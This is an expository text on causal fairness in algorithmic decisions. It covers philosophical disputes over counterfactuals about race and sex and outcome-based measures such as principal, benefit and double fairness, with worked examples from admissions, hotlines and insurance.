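Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects both depend on questions such as what education a female applicant would have had as a man. To answer them, one has to know what "had she been a man" means. In the model, it means setting $S$ to $s'$ and recomputing whatever depends on it, but some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers doubt that anything in the world corresponds to this step. If they are right, these measures have no definite value, however much data one collects. Measures that only compare the results of decisions across groups avoid this problem because they never vary $S$.

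### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland published the slogan "no causation without manipulation" in 1986. As Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation*, nobody has to be able to carry out the manipulation, which may be unethical or physically impossible, but one must be able to say what it would be. Applied to race, the argument runs:

1. The effect of a cause on a person is the difference between what would happen to that person with it and without it.
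2. Something can be a cause in this sense only if an experimenter could, in principle, assign it to people.
3. Nobody could assign a race to a person, because race is an attribute of the person and not something that happens to them.
4. So race has no effect on anyone, and "the decision this person would have got as a member of another race" has no value.

Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, still gives race a role in causal studies, because the effects of genuine causes can differ by race. For example, a training programme might help one racial group more than another.

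Judea Pearl rejects the second premise. As Lewis (2026) summarises his reply in *Non-Manipulable Causes*, a structural causal model defines a variable's effect by replacing its equation, whether or not anyone could physically make the change. If this reply works, the argument does not rule out any measure that varies $S$. But the reply only justifies writing $S\leftarrow s'$ and leaves open what the expression refers to.

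Weinberger (2023) explains the problem better in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. It would be unethical to make people smoke for an experiment, but we know what that experiment would look like. With race, the question is whether we can think about a change in race separately from changes in everything else about the person. If we cannot, saying that a person's race caused her rejection is no different from saying that her race is evidence of whatever caused it.

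Race may also have too many possible manipulations. One could change a person's appearance, how others classify her, or the society she grows up in, and each change would have different effects. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, suggests that when we cannot manipulate a property, causal claims about it are often unclear or ambiguous, and that other causal claims can often take their place. I think Holland's argument is best read the same way, as allowing claims about the effects of race as long as we say which change we mean.

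### Race and sex as social positions

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that to call something discrimination is both to describe it and to condemn it. On this view, detecting discrimination requires an account of the social meanings that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of how to treat people given those meanings. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) turn this argument into an objection to causal graphs.

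They distinguish causing something from constituting it. August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere; it is part of summer. Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope are likewise part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of being Catholic "apart from" them. In their view, the expectation that mathematics is for men is in the same way part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the reasoning in premises, which come to this:

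1. Race or sex can be a cause in a causal model only if one can change it independently of the model's other variables. This requirement is called *modularity*.
2. Features that the model places downstream of race or sex, such as names or choice of department, partly constitute it.
3. One cannot change a category independently of what constitutes it.
4. So causal models cannot represent discrimination by race or sex.

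To support the second premise, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. The "direct effect of sex" therefore matters morally because of social patterns that the graph treats as separate, indirect effects.

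The example shows that social patterns help explain why discrimination is wrong, but it does not show that these patterns are part of what sex is. Similarly, a person's peanut allergy explains why it is wrong to offer her peanuts, but the allergy is not part of what a peanut is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also grant that one can vary a single person's features, for example by imagining a Catholic who never goes to Mass. Their claim is about society. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something else. But counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant in a society that otherwise stays the same. It also changes $S$ together with everything downstream, so it matters less whether the link between them is causal or constitutive. Path-specific effects are more vulnerable to their objection, because $A(1,M(0))$ requires changing the category while holding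 one of its supposed constituents fixed.

### Which counterfactual?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Whether it is true depends on which facts about Nora stay fixed when her race is changed. Choosing those facts requires a theory of what race is, and designers of fair algorithms seldom state theirs, even though their judgments of fairness depend on it.

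The 2020 US Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County* shows how much the choice can matter. As Mossé and colleagues describe it, an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

Kasirzadeh and Smart go further and argue that no acceptable theory of race suits counterfactual fairness. Sceptics deny that race exists. Constructivists, who hold that societies create racial categories, define race by its place in a social hierarchy, which arguably cannot vary for one person alone. The remaining view, that race is a biological essence, is scientifically outdated. But Kasirzadeh and Smart dismiss constructivism too quickly, since a constructivist can describe what would change if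 one person occupied a different position in the same hierarchy. Their practical advice is sound. It is that designers should answer ten kinds of question, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

### Changing what the decision maker sees

In 2011 Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying *perceived* race. An experiment can then change the name an employer sees, and nobody has to imagine the applicant as someone else. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. They chose the names using birth records and a survey, leaving out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but which respondents did not recognise as such.

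This approach works for the name-swap test and, where the employer knows only what is in the file, for the direct effect of race. It does not work for counterfactual fairness because, as Weinberger points out, what an employer perceives today cannot explain how an applicant got her qualifications.

The approach also depends on social theory. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that any such test presupposes a view of what race is and of what treatment is fair in light of it. For instance, a name may change how an employer interprets the applicant's university or home town. The theory determines whether that is a flaw in the experiment or part of the discrimination.

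In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race instead as a "bundle of sticks", with many components, some of which a researcher can vary. They present the proposal again in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025). This view still permits measures that intervene on one component, such as the test for proxy discrimination by Kilbertus and colleagues, which changes a proxy and never race itself. But Weinberger objects that the view does not explain why changing a name tests for *racial* discrimination, since most name changes would not.

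Weinberger's own answer is *signal manipulation*, in which the researcher leaves race alone and gives a signal of race the value it would have had if the person's race had been different. Similarly, a researcher can test whether authenticity raises the price of a painting by telling buyers that an original is a forgery, even though no one can turn a forgery into an original. Society creates the value of authenticity, but authenticity is still distinct from its signals, and Weinberger thinks the same is true of race.

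Signal manipulation gives a clear meaning to the direct effect, and to other path-specific effects that run through a known set of signals. It stops working when nobody can list the signals. After a 2016 US presidential debate, academics restaged it with actors of the opposite sex copying each candidate's words and gestures. Many spectators liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the original. Her sex may still have hurt her, because people may judge the same smile differently on a man. The actor could smile less to correct for this, but then it is unclear what else he should change. Weinberger accepts that at this point the causal claim no longer has a clear meaning.

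But he thinks the law needs causal claims about race. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about her, a court could not tell apart an employer who rejects her for her race and one who simply dislikes her.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Mossé and colleagues argue that race can be a cause even though it cannot be separated from its constituents. They compare it to colour. A bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Turning the object blue would also change its shade, yet its colour still causes the pecking. Similarly, they treat race as a summary of lower-level features such as ancestry, appearance and schooling. They put race and its constituents in separate models, and require modularity only within each model.

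The approach requires *causal consistency*, which means that different lower-level changes that amount to the same change of race must have at least approximately the same effect. The bird example meets this requirement, because any change from a shade of red to a shade of blue stops the bird from pecking. On a résumé, however, replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" may affect callbacks differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If the effects differ widely, there is no single effect of race. Mossé and colleagues regard whether they do as largely an empirical question. Their reply therefore defends counterfactual fairness in principle, but only when the different ways of changing race lead to similar decisions.

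They also find a causal question in the constructivist position. Suppose a girl is not allowed to watch a violent television series "because she is a child". This can mean that she could watch it if she were an adult, or that she could watch it if society had different norms about childhood. The fairness measures use the first meaning, applied to race, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to know how changing the norms would change the category.

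Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that an effect of race need not hold everything else equal, although many defenders and critics of causal models assume it must. His unit of analysis is a decision maker reading a file. For example, a prosecutor could read about a Black or a white suspect, with both files naming Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Alternatively, the white suspect's file could name the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white area. Both comparisons are causal because each compares how the same prosecutor would respond to two possible files, but the second changes the neighborhood along with race.

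In the interview example from the previous section, holding qualifications at group 0's levels gives an effect of −17 percentage points. If each group instead has its own typical qualifications, the effect, which Leavitt calls a *within-race* effect, is −29 points. This choice changed the conclusion when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning. Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates under the within-race effect, but showed no such preference when all else was held equal.

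Leavitt's reply makes it possible to compare groups without imagining an applicant's life as a member of another race. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a decision was counterfactually fair to a particular applicant. Within-race effects also need careful interpretation, because the 15-point gap that remained when the employer applied group 0's rule to everyone would count as one, even though the employer would then be ignoring group membership.

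### Keeping race fixed and reasoning backwards

Another response is to stop varying $S$. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises counterfactuals that keep every equation and change the background factors, whereas ordinary counterfactuals keep the background factors and replace an equation. Suppose a total is the sum of two parts, each equal to 1, and we ask what would have been different had the total been 3. An intervention sets the total to 3 and leaves the parts at 1. Backtracking changes the parts so that they sum to 3, for example by making either one 2 or both 1.5. Since several changes would work, the analyst must say which changes in background count as small or likely.

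Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, apply this to discrimination by keeping a person's race as it is and asking what else would explain a different decision. Suppose an employer hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Only minority applicants then need to be qualified to get the job. One of their criteria requires the circumstances under which a person would get each decision to have the same distribution as in the whole population. Another compares how much would have to change for members of each group to get a different decision.

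These criteria replace counterfactual fairness and can lead to different conclusions about the same predictor. Bynum and colleagues tested four predictors on the law-school data described earlier, including a random one and one designed to be counterfactually fair. When they counted the LSAT score among a student's opportunities, none of the four met the criterion. Even random decisions cannot equalise scores that already differ between groups, so the result partly reflects the society the applicants come from.

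Backtracking involves no intervention, so it avoids Holland's objection and does not need modularity. But the law-school model still contains an equation in which race influences test scores, and the analyst must decide which features count as opportunities. Kasirzadeh and Smart's demand for an explicit social theory therefore applies to backtracking too.

### A changed name and a different childhood

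A researcher can actually change the name on an application, and if an employer then responds differently, that is good evidence of discrimination. The constructivist objection limits what else we can conclude. Mossé and colleagues note that few real people may match the résumé with the second name, so the result may not describe typical applicants. This hardly excuses an employer who treats the two applications differently. But if the employer treats them alike, other comparisons, such as a degree from Harvard with one from Howard, might still reveal discrimination.

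A lifetime of different schooling is much harder to test than a different name on an application. Suppose a college with a cut-off score of 158 rejects a Black applicant who scored 150, and we want to know whether it would have admitted him had he been white. We can't find out by changing his name, but the effect of his schools on his score is an ordinary causal question, which a lottery for school places could help to answer. Suppose the schools most white children in his city attend would have raised his score to 156. He would still have been rejected, so the rule seems to treat him fairly. But if being white also means that his parents would have been wealthier, and this would have added another 5 points, he would have scored 161 and been admitted. We could determine both effects from data, but not whether the comparison should include wealth.

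Weinberger remarks that a candidate who complains about last week's rejection is not asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. In that case, she might never have applied. This is a good reason to use the narrower test when judging an employer's conduct. But to measure the disadvantages that build up before anyone applies, an analyst can replace "had he been white" with specific changes, such as different schools alone or different schools and more family wealth, and report the decision under each.

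## Fairness judged by what decisions do to people

A second family of causal fairness measures varies the decision and leaves $S$ unchanged, since a college can choose whom to admit but cannot change an applicant's race. This avoids the dispute over what changing $S$ would mean. These measures assess how decisions relate to potential outcomes, for example whether the college admits equal shares of the Black and white applicants who would graduate if admitted.

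*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason not to change $S$. Suppose a girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. She would not have needed a tutor if she had been a boy, so a school that made its decision as if she were a boy might not give her a tutor, even though discrimination is the reason she needs one. This is a good objection to counterfactual fairness when the decision is whether to offer help.

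### Three measures, one set of applicants

Let $A=1$ mean admission. $Y(1)$ is whether an applicant would graduate if this college admitted her, and $Y(0)$ is whether she would graduate, from some other college, if it rejected her. Nilforoshan and colleagues define three measures for this case, with $\perp$ for statistical independence:

- *Counterfactual predictive parity*, $Y(1)\perp S\mid A=0$: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in every group.
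- *Counterfactual equalized odds*, $A\perp S\mid Y(1)$: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of every group, and likewise among those who would not.
- *Principal fairness*, $A\perp S\mid Y(0),Y(1)$: among applicants with the same pair of potential outcomes, the college admits the same share of every group.

Coston and colleagues proposed the first two for risk scores. They used $Y(0)$ instead of $Y(1)$ because an agency that scores risk wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. Imai and Jiang (2020) proposed principal fairness in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They hold that one should not discriminate among people whom a decision would affect in the same way.

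Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the college, and none of them would graduate only if rejected.

| Would graduate | Group 0: applicants | Group 0: admitted | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Only if admitted | 20 | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| Neither way | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |

The admission rates are 80%, 40% and 10% in both groups, so the policy satisfies principal fairness. But 70 applicants in each group would graduate if admitted, and the college admits 48 of them from group 0 and only 36 from group 1, which violates counterfactual equalized odds. The policy also violates counterfactual predictive parity, because 45% of the rejected applicants in group 0 and 56% of those in group 1 would have graduated if admitted. Both gaps arise because the college prefers people who would graduate anyway, and group 0 has more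 of them. Imai and Jiang prove that if the groups have the same mix of strata, a policy that satisfies principal fairness also satisfies counterfactual equalized odds.

The college could meet counterfactual equalized odds by admitting 12 more people from group 1 who would graduate only if admitted. It would then admit 64% of that stratum in group 1 and 40% in group 0, which violates principal fairness. The choice between the two measures depends on whether an applicant's prospects elsewhere should matter. If places are a reward for being able to finish the course, $Y(0)$ is irrelevant. If they are meant for people who need them, the difference between the first two rows of the table matters. But principal fairness does not require the college to favour people in need. A college could satisfy it while giving every place to applicants who would graduate anyway, and so produce no extra graduates.

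A lottery satisfies both principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds, so these measures are easy to meet. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that when a policy satisfies either one, there is almost always an alternative that is better for every stakeholder in a broad class.

Neither principal fairness nor counterfactual fairness implies the other. Imai and Jiang show this with an example, restated here for a college. Family wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and wealthier families are more likely to belong to group 1, but group membership does not affect wealth. Neither wealth nor group is related to graduation. If the college admits everyone with wealth of at least 0.4, nobody's group affects the decision, so the rule is counterfactually fair. Yet it admits 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0 in every stratum. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 for group 1 alone brings both rates to 36%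 and satisfies principal fairness, but it violates counterfactual fairness because the college now rejects some members of group 1 whom it would have admitted as members of group 0.

### Outcomes that past decisions have altered

Older criteria use the observed outcome $Y$, which depends partly on the decision. In the table, the college admitted 48 of the 58 people in group 0 who graduated (83%) and 36 of the 40 in group 1 (90%). Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits a smaller share of group 1 than of group 0, but an auditor with only these records would conclude that it favours group 1. The records don't show that 30 people in group 1 failed to graduate only because the college rejected them, compared with 12 in group 0.

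Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulated how this can hurt the people a fairness criterion should protect. In the simulated school district, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. It then adopts a risk score whose error rates on recorded results are equal across the two groups. In each group, the score flags 80% of students who failed and 10% of those who passed.

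A student who passed because of a tutor counts as a pass, so the score usually misses students like her. By these figures, if tutoring always works, the score flags only 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. A district that gave tutors only to flagged students would therefore help fewer of the minority students who need one than before, and more of the majority students who do. Mishler and colleagues find that minority students are worse off once tutoring works for more than about half of those who would otherwise fail.

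Coston and colleagues found a similar effect when they corrected a score for fairness. In their simulated data, the original score predicted what would happen without treatment equally well for both groups. They then adjusted it to equalise error rates on observed outcomes. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the average error rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group that had received more treatment in the past and 0.64 in the group that had received less.

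They also studied more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff investigate about half of all calls. At that rate, a model trained on recorded outcomes would have dismissed nearly half of the cases in which social workers eventually removed the child from home, while a model of the risk if staff did not investigate would have caught 73% of them. Missing nearly half of these cases is a serious failure, even though removal reflects the social workers' judgment and does not directly measure danger.

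Consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding are enough to estimate counterfactual equalized odds, because it involves only one potential outcome per person. Principal fairness involves both, and even a perfect experiment cannot reveal their joint distribution because it observes only one outcome per person. Imai and Jiang therefore assume *monotonicity*, which here means that nobody would graduate only if rejected. In group 0, 70% would graduate if admitted and 50% if rejected, so under this assumption 20% would graduate only if admitted. The assumption is doubtful, since a student who fails at a demanding college may have finished an easier course elsewhere.

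Under such assumptions, one can test whether an algorithm makes human decisions fairer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes such a test for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Within each stratum, the analyst measures the largest gap in decisions between groups and checks whether it is smaller when judges see a risk score.

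### Equal treatment for equal benefit

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, base their measure on something a decision maker can estimate. A policy satisfies *benefit fairness* if people who would gain equally from treatment, as far as their covariates show, have the same chance of getting it whatever their group:

$$P(A=1\mid \tau=\delta,\,S=0)=P(A=1\mid \tau=\delta,\,S=1)\quad\text{for every }\delta$$

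Here $\tau$ is the conditional average treatment effect given $S$ and $X$.

In their example, surgeons can operate on only half of cancer patients. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of survival by one third of the severity, for men and women alike. The surgeons operate on everyone with a severity above 0.5. This satisfies benefit fairness, but the men tend to be more severely ill, so 75% of men and 25% of women have surgery. Among patients whom surgery would save, 88% of men and 50% of women get it, so the policy violates principal fairness.

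Plečko and Bareinboim reply that no surgeon can tell which patients surgery would save. I think they are right that the gap is not evidence of bias. Many of the women surgery would save have mild disease and look just like women it would not save. Equalising the treatment rates would also save fewer lives. By our calculation, operating on the sickest half of each sex would save about 116 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 125 under the original policy.

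Requiring benefit fairness does not reduce the number of lives saved. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that an optimal policy under a fixed budget treats people in order of benefit and, if places run out among people with equal benefit, chooses among them by lottery, with the same chance in each group. This also makes benefit fairness a weak requirement, since it allows any difference in treatment that follows from a difference in benefit, even when injustice created the difference in benefit.

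They therefore offer a stronger version, *causal benefit fairness*, which removes chosen influences of $S$ on the benefit. Suppose women in the example are less severely ill because regular screening finds their cancers earlier, and the surgeons consider this influence unfair. They would calculate what each woman's benefit would have been with a man's severity, and use the adjusted figures to decide who gets an operation. This version brings back the question of what a woman would have been like as a man. It also seems the wrong remedy here, because sicker men would lose operations to healthier women who already had the advantage of early diagnosis.

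Plečko and Bareinboim also examined 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, of whom doctors put 10.6% on a ventilator. Men were about 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get one. Within each of ten bands of estimated benefit, women were less likely than men to get a ventilator. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit would reduce the gap to about 0.9 points. The consistency across bands suggests bias, but the benefit is an estimate of how much a patient's oxygen level improves within hours. If doctors responded to signs of distress that the records omit, patients in the same band may not have had the same need.

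Decisions can also change what people are able to gain later. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) studies repeated decisions and compares how much each group's qualifications improve over time. It concludes that benefit fairness need not conflict with equal improvement.

### Equal places, unequal jobs

A policy can distribute places fairly and still leave one group much worse off. Bian and colleagues call fairness in the decisions *action fairness* and fairness in their results *outcome fairness*. (*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) calls the latter "value fairness".) Let $\pi(s,x)$ be the probability of treatment for people in group $s$ with covariates $x$, and let $f^\pi(s,x)$ be their average outcome under the policy. The two conditions are

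$$\pi(0,x)=\pi(1,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^\pi(0,x)=f^\pi(1,x)\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

Bian and colleagues call this pair of conditions "equal opportunity", which is easily confused with equality of opportunity as defined earlier. The earlier definition compares people who would succeed, whereas theirs compares people with the same covariates, so their condition on actions is closer to the name-swap test. They also give a version based on counterfactual fairness.

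The outcome used in these fairness conditions can differ from the reward. For example, an insurer's reward is its profit, while fairness concerns what customers get. Two drivers may pay the same premium for the same cover, yet one may have more trouble getting claims paid.

Admitting two groups to job training at equal rates can widen the gap in employment between them. Suppose that, among people with the same covariates, 30% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 find work without training, and that training raises these figures to 70% and 40%. Group 1 gains less because more of its members lack transport or have relatives to care for, and so drop out. If the programme admits half of each group, 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 find work. The gap is then 20 percentage points, twice what it was without the programme.

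The programme could equalise employment by admitting all of group 1 and a quarter of group 0, so that 40% of each group would find work. But admission would then be unequal, and if the groups are equally large, the programme would need 25% more places to produce the same number of jobs. Paying for transport and childcare would address the cause, but a policy that only chooses whom to admit cannot do that.

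### When both kinds of fairness are possible

Bian and colleagues prove conditions under which fair policies exist. By varying its admission rate, the programme can give each group any employment rate between that group's rate without training and its rate with training. Under the conditions for outcome fairness, the groups can have equal outcomes if these ranges overlap for every set of covariates. Here the ranges are 20% to 40% for group 1 and 30% to 70% for the other group, so employment can be equalised. If training raised group 1's rate only to 25%, the ranges would not overlap, and no admissions policy could equalise employment.

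A policy that is fair in both senses must admit both groups at the same rate and produce equal outcomes. This is possible only if the group that does better without training does no better than the other group when both are trained. Suppose training raised employment from 30% to 50% in group 0 and from 20% to 60% in group 1. Admitting half of each group would then give both an employment rate of 40%. When such an admission rate exists, it is the only one, unless the groups have equal outcomes both with and without training.

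But admitting everyone would give employment rates of 50% and 60%, so both groups would do better than under the doubly fair policy. Perfect fairness in both senses can mean withholding help from everyone until the results match, which a programme with enough places should not do.

When no doubly fair policy exists, Bian and colleagues look for policies that come close. They measure the average squared difference between groups in treatment probabilities (action unfairness) and in outcomes (outcome unfairness). They then pick the policy with the highest value on the Pareto frontier for these two scores, which they call the fairness frontier. Reward comes second to fairness, so if a doubly fair policy exists, it is the only one on the frontier, however low its value.

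A weighted sum of the two scores would miss part of the frontier, just as no penalty on harm could select the Broad policy in the earlier clinic example. Suppose three policies have action and outcome scores of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). No weighted sum selects the middle one, because one of the others always has a lower total. Bian and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the two weighted scores,

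$$\max\{\alpha\,\Delta_1(\pi),\ (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_2(\pi)\},$$

where $\Delta_1$ is action unfairness and $\Delta_2$ outcome unfairness. With $\alpha=0.5$, the three policies score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so the middle one wins. The algorithm repeats this for a grid of values of $\alpha$, breaks ties by the sum of the two scores, and allows some slack for estimation error. It then chooses the candidate with the highest estimated value.

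### Car insurance and entrepreneurship training

Bian and colleagues tested the method on 18,276 Belgian car-insurance records and on 335 North American undergraduates who had applied for entrepreneurship training. The protected attribute was sex in both cases. The insurer decides whether to classify a driver as high-risk, and its reward is the premium minus claims. The training programme decides whom to admit, and its reward is whether a student then works in a start-up. Without a limit on places, the best admissions policy was to admit everyone, so Bian and colleagues capped admissions at 179, the number actually admitted.

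| Method | Insurance: value | Insurance: action unfairness | Insurance: outcome unfairness | Training: value | Training: action unfairness | Training: outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
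| Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

In the insurance data, double fairness removed about nine tenths of the action unfairness and five sixths of the outcome unfairness. Bian and colleagues describe its value as similar to that of the reward-only policy. That seems generous, because its value was 0.78 lower, nearly as large a loss as the other fair policies' 0.79 to 0.96.

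These figures are also weak evidence about real insurance. The dataset contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula that included a term for the driver's sex but none for the risk classification. Any estimated effect of classifying a driver as high-risk therefore probably reflects which drivers already had that label.

The training result looks more impressive, though the sample includes only about 89 women and the paper reports the figures without margins of error. If each rule gives every applicant a definite yes or no, the action scores imply that sex alone would change the decision for 68% of applicant profiles under the reward-only policy and 9% under double fairness. Double fairness lowers the estimated share of students who go on to work in start-ups by only one percentage point.

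The chosen training policy is not on the fairness frontier either, because the policy optimized only for action fairness scored as fairer on both measures in the table. The slack probably explains this. Bian and colleagues' formula for setting the slack on the insurance data would give about 0.26 for 335 students, which is larger than either of the chosen policy's unfairness scores. In a sample this small, the method trades some fairness for reward. That may well be sensible, since the fairer policy would have reduced the share of students working in start-ups from 22% to 15%.

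## Learning a policy under causal fairness constraints

Double fairness limits the gaps between groups in decisions and outcomes, but it does not distinguish permitted causal paths from forbidden ones. Nabi and colleagues published the first method that makes this distinction while learning a policy. Their example is a simplified child-welfare hotline, where screeners decide which calls warrant a caseworker visit.

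Let $S$ be the family's race and $A$ the decision to send a caseworker. Let $M$ be facts about the family that race may influence but that screeners may properly consider because they predict abuse, and let $X$ be covariates that race does not influence. The outcome $Y$ is a score that combines whether the authorities later separate the child from the family and whether the child is later hospitalized. Nabi and colleagues forbid the direct path $S\to A$. They also allow race to affect the outcome only through $M$, which rules out $S\to Y$ and $S\to A\to Y$.

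Bias can come from the records or from the new rule. If screeners used to investigate Black families on weaker evidence, an algorithm that learns from the records can continue the practice. Nabi and colleagues call this *retrospective bias*. A new rule can also use race improperly even if the records are unbiased, which they call *prospective bias*. A method has to deal with both, and with the confounding that affects any policy learned from past records.

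### Fitting a fair world

The hotline controls only whom it visits, not how courts and hospitals act afterwards. Nabi and colleagues therefore leave the models of decisions and outcomes alone. They change only the model of $S$ given $X$ and the model of $M$ given $S$ and $X$. They can do this because those two models are enough to estimate the forbidden effects. For the direct effect of race on the decision, the estimate is

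$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\frac{1[S_i=1]}{p(S_i\mid X_i)}\,\frac{p(M_i\mid S=0,X_i)}{p(M_i\mid S=1,X_i)}-\frac{1[S_i=0]}{p(S_i\mid X_i)}\right\}A_i$$

where $1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p(S_i\mid X_i)$ makes the groups comparable in $X$, as in the inverse-probability estimate of a policy's value. The ratio in the middle gives more weight to families in group 1 whose records are typical of group 0, which makes the groups comparable in $M$ too. Replacing $A_i$ with $Y_i$ gives the forbidden effect on the outcome. As in Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world" for predictions, the method then fits the two models to the data while keeping both effects at or near zero.

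Suppose there is no $X$, and $M$ records whether anyone has reported the family before. Among families without an earlier report, screeners visit group 1 more often than group 0 by 20 percentage points. Among families with an earlier report, they visit group 1 less often by 10 points. If 30% of group 0 have an earlier report, the direct effect is $0.7\times0.20-0.3\times0.10=0.11$. It would be zero if two thirds of group 0 had an earlier report, so the fair world contains more families with one, but its screeners behave exactly as before.

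Nabi and colleagues conclude that the forbidden effects stay at zero whatever policy the hotline adopts, because they built fairness into parts of the model that a policy does not change. I think this claim is too strong. For example, a rule that sends a caseworker to every family in group 1 and to none in group 0 has a direct effect of 1 at every value of $M$, so its average direct effect is 1 for any mix of families. In their proof, they assume that average decisions and outcomes, given $S$, $M$ and $X$, stay as they were in the records, but a new policy changes them.

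The next step of the method excludes the discriminatory rule by stopping the policy from using a new family's $S$ or $M$. Race then has no causal path to a single decision based only on $X$. The guarantee about outcomes is less secure. For example, if courts treat the two groups differently only after a caseworker has visited, a policy with more visits would increase the direct effect of race on separation. Anyone who uses the method should estimate that effect again under the policy it produces.

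### Ignoring what the hotline knows about a new family

The policy cannot use a new family's recorded $S$ and $M$ because new cases come from the actual world, as they do for Nabi and Shpitser's predictions. One option is to predict the result of each decision for every combination of $S$ and $M$, then average the predictions using the fair world's probabilities for families with the same $X$. The other is to replace the family's $S$ and $M$ with random draws from the fair world.

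Both options discard information. Suppose two callers have the same $X$, but one reports a parent with a long history of drug use and the other a parent with none. If drug use belongs to $M$, averaging gives both families the same decision, and with random draws the decisions differ only by chance. As a result, a child in danger may not get a visit.

Nabi and colleagues acknowledge this loss and note that allowing more parts of the model to change could bring the fair world closer to the actual one, but the policy would then have to ignore more of the information about each new case. They leave open the general problem of converting an individual's record into its fair equivalent. Chiappa's method does this, but only under stronger assumptions.

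### What the constraints cost

Nabi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with several ways of learning a policy. *Q-learning* starts with the final decision, predicting the outcome of each option and picking the best. It then does the same for each earlier decision, assuming the best option will be chosen at every later one. *Value search*, described in the first section, searches directly through a class of policies. *G-estimation* models only how much each decision improves the outcome compared with a reference decision.

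| Simulation | Method | Existing decisions | Fair policy | Unrestricted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | Q-learning | 4.82 | 6.104 | 7.219 |
| Two decisions | Value search | 4.82 | 6.272 | 7.622 |
| One decision | Q-learning | 0.24 | 1.189 | 1.414 |
| One decision | Value search | 0.24 | 1.056 | 1.134 |
| One decision | G-estimation | 0.24 | 1.312 | 1.375 |

With two decisions, the fair policies achieved just over half of the unrestricted policies' improvement over existing decisions. With one decision, they achieved between 81% and 94% of the improvement. The loss depends on the simulation's design, and Nabi and colleagues deliberately made the protected attribute useful for predicting the outcome in the two-decision simulation. The results still show that a fair policy can be much better than current practice even when it is clearly worse than the unrestricted optimum.

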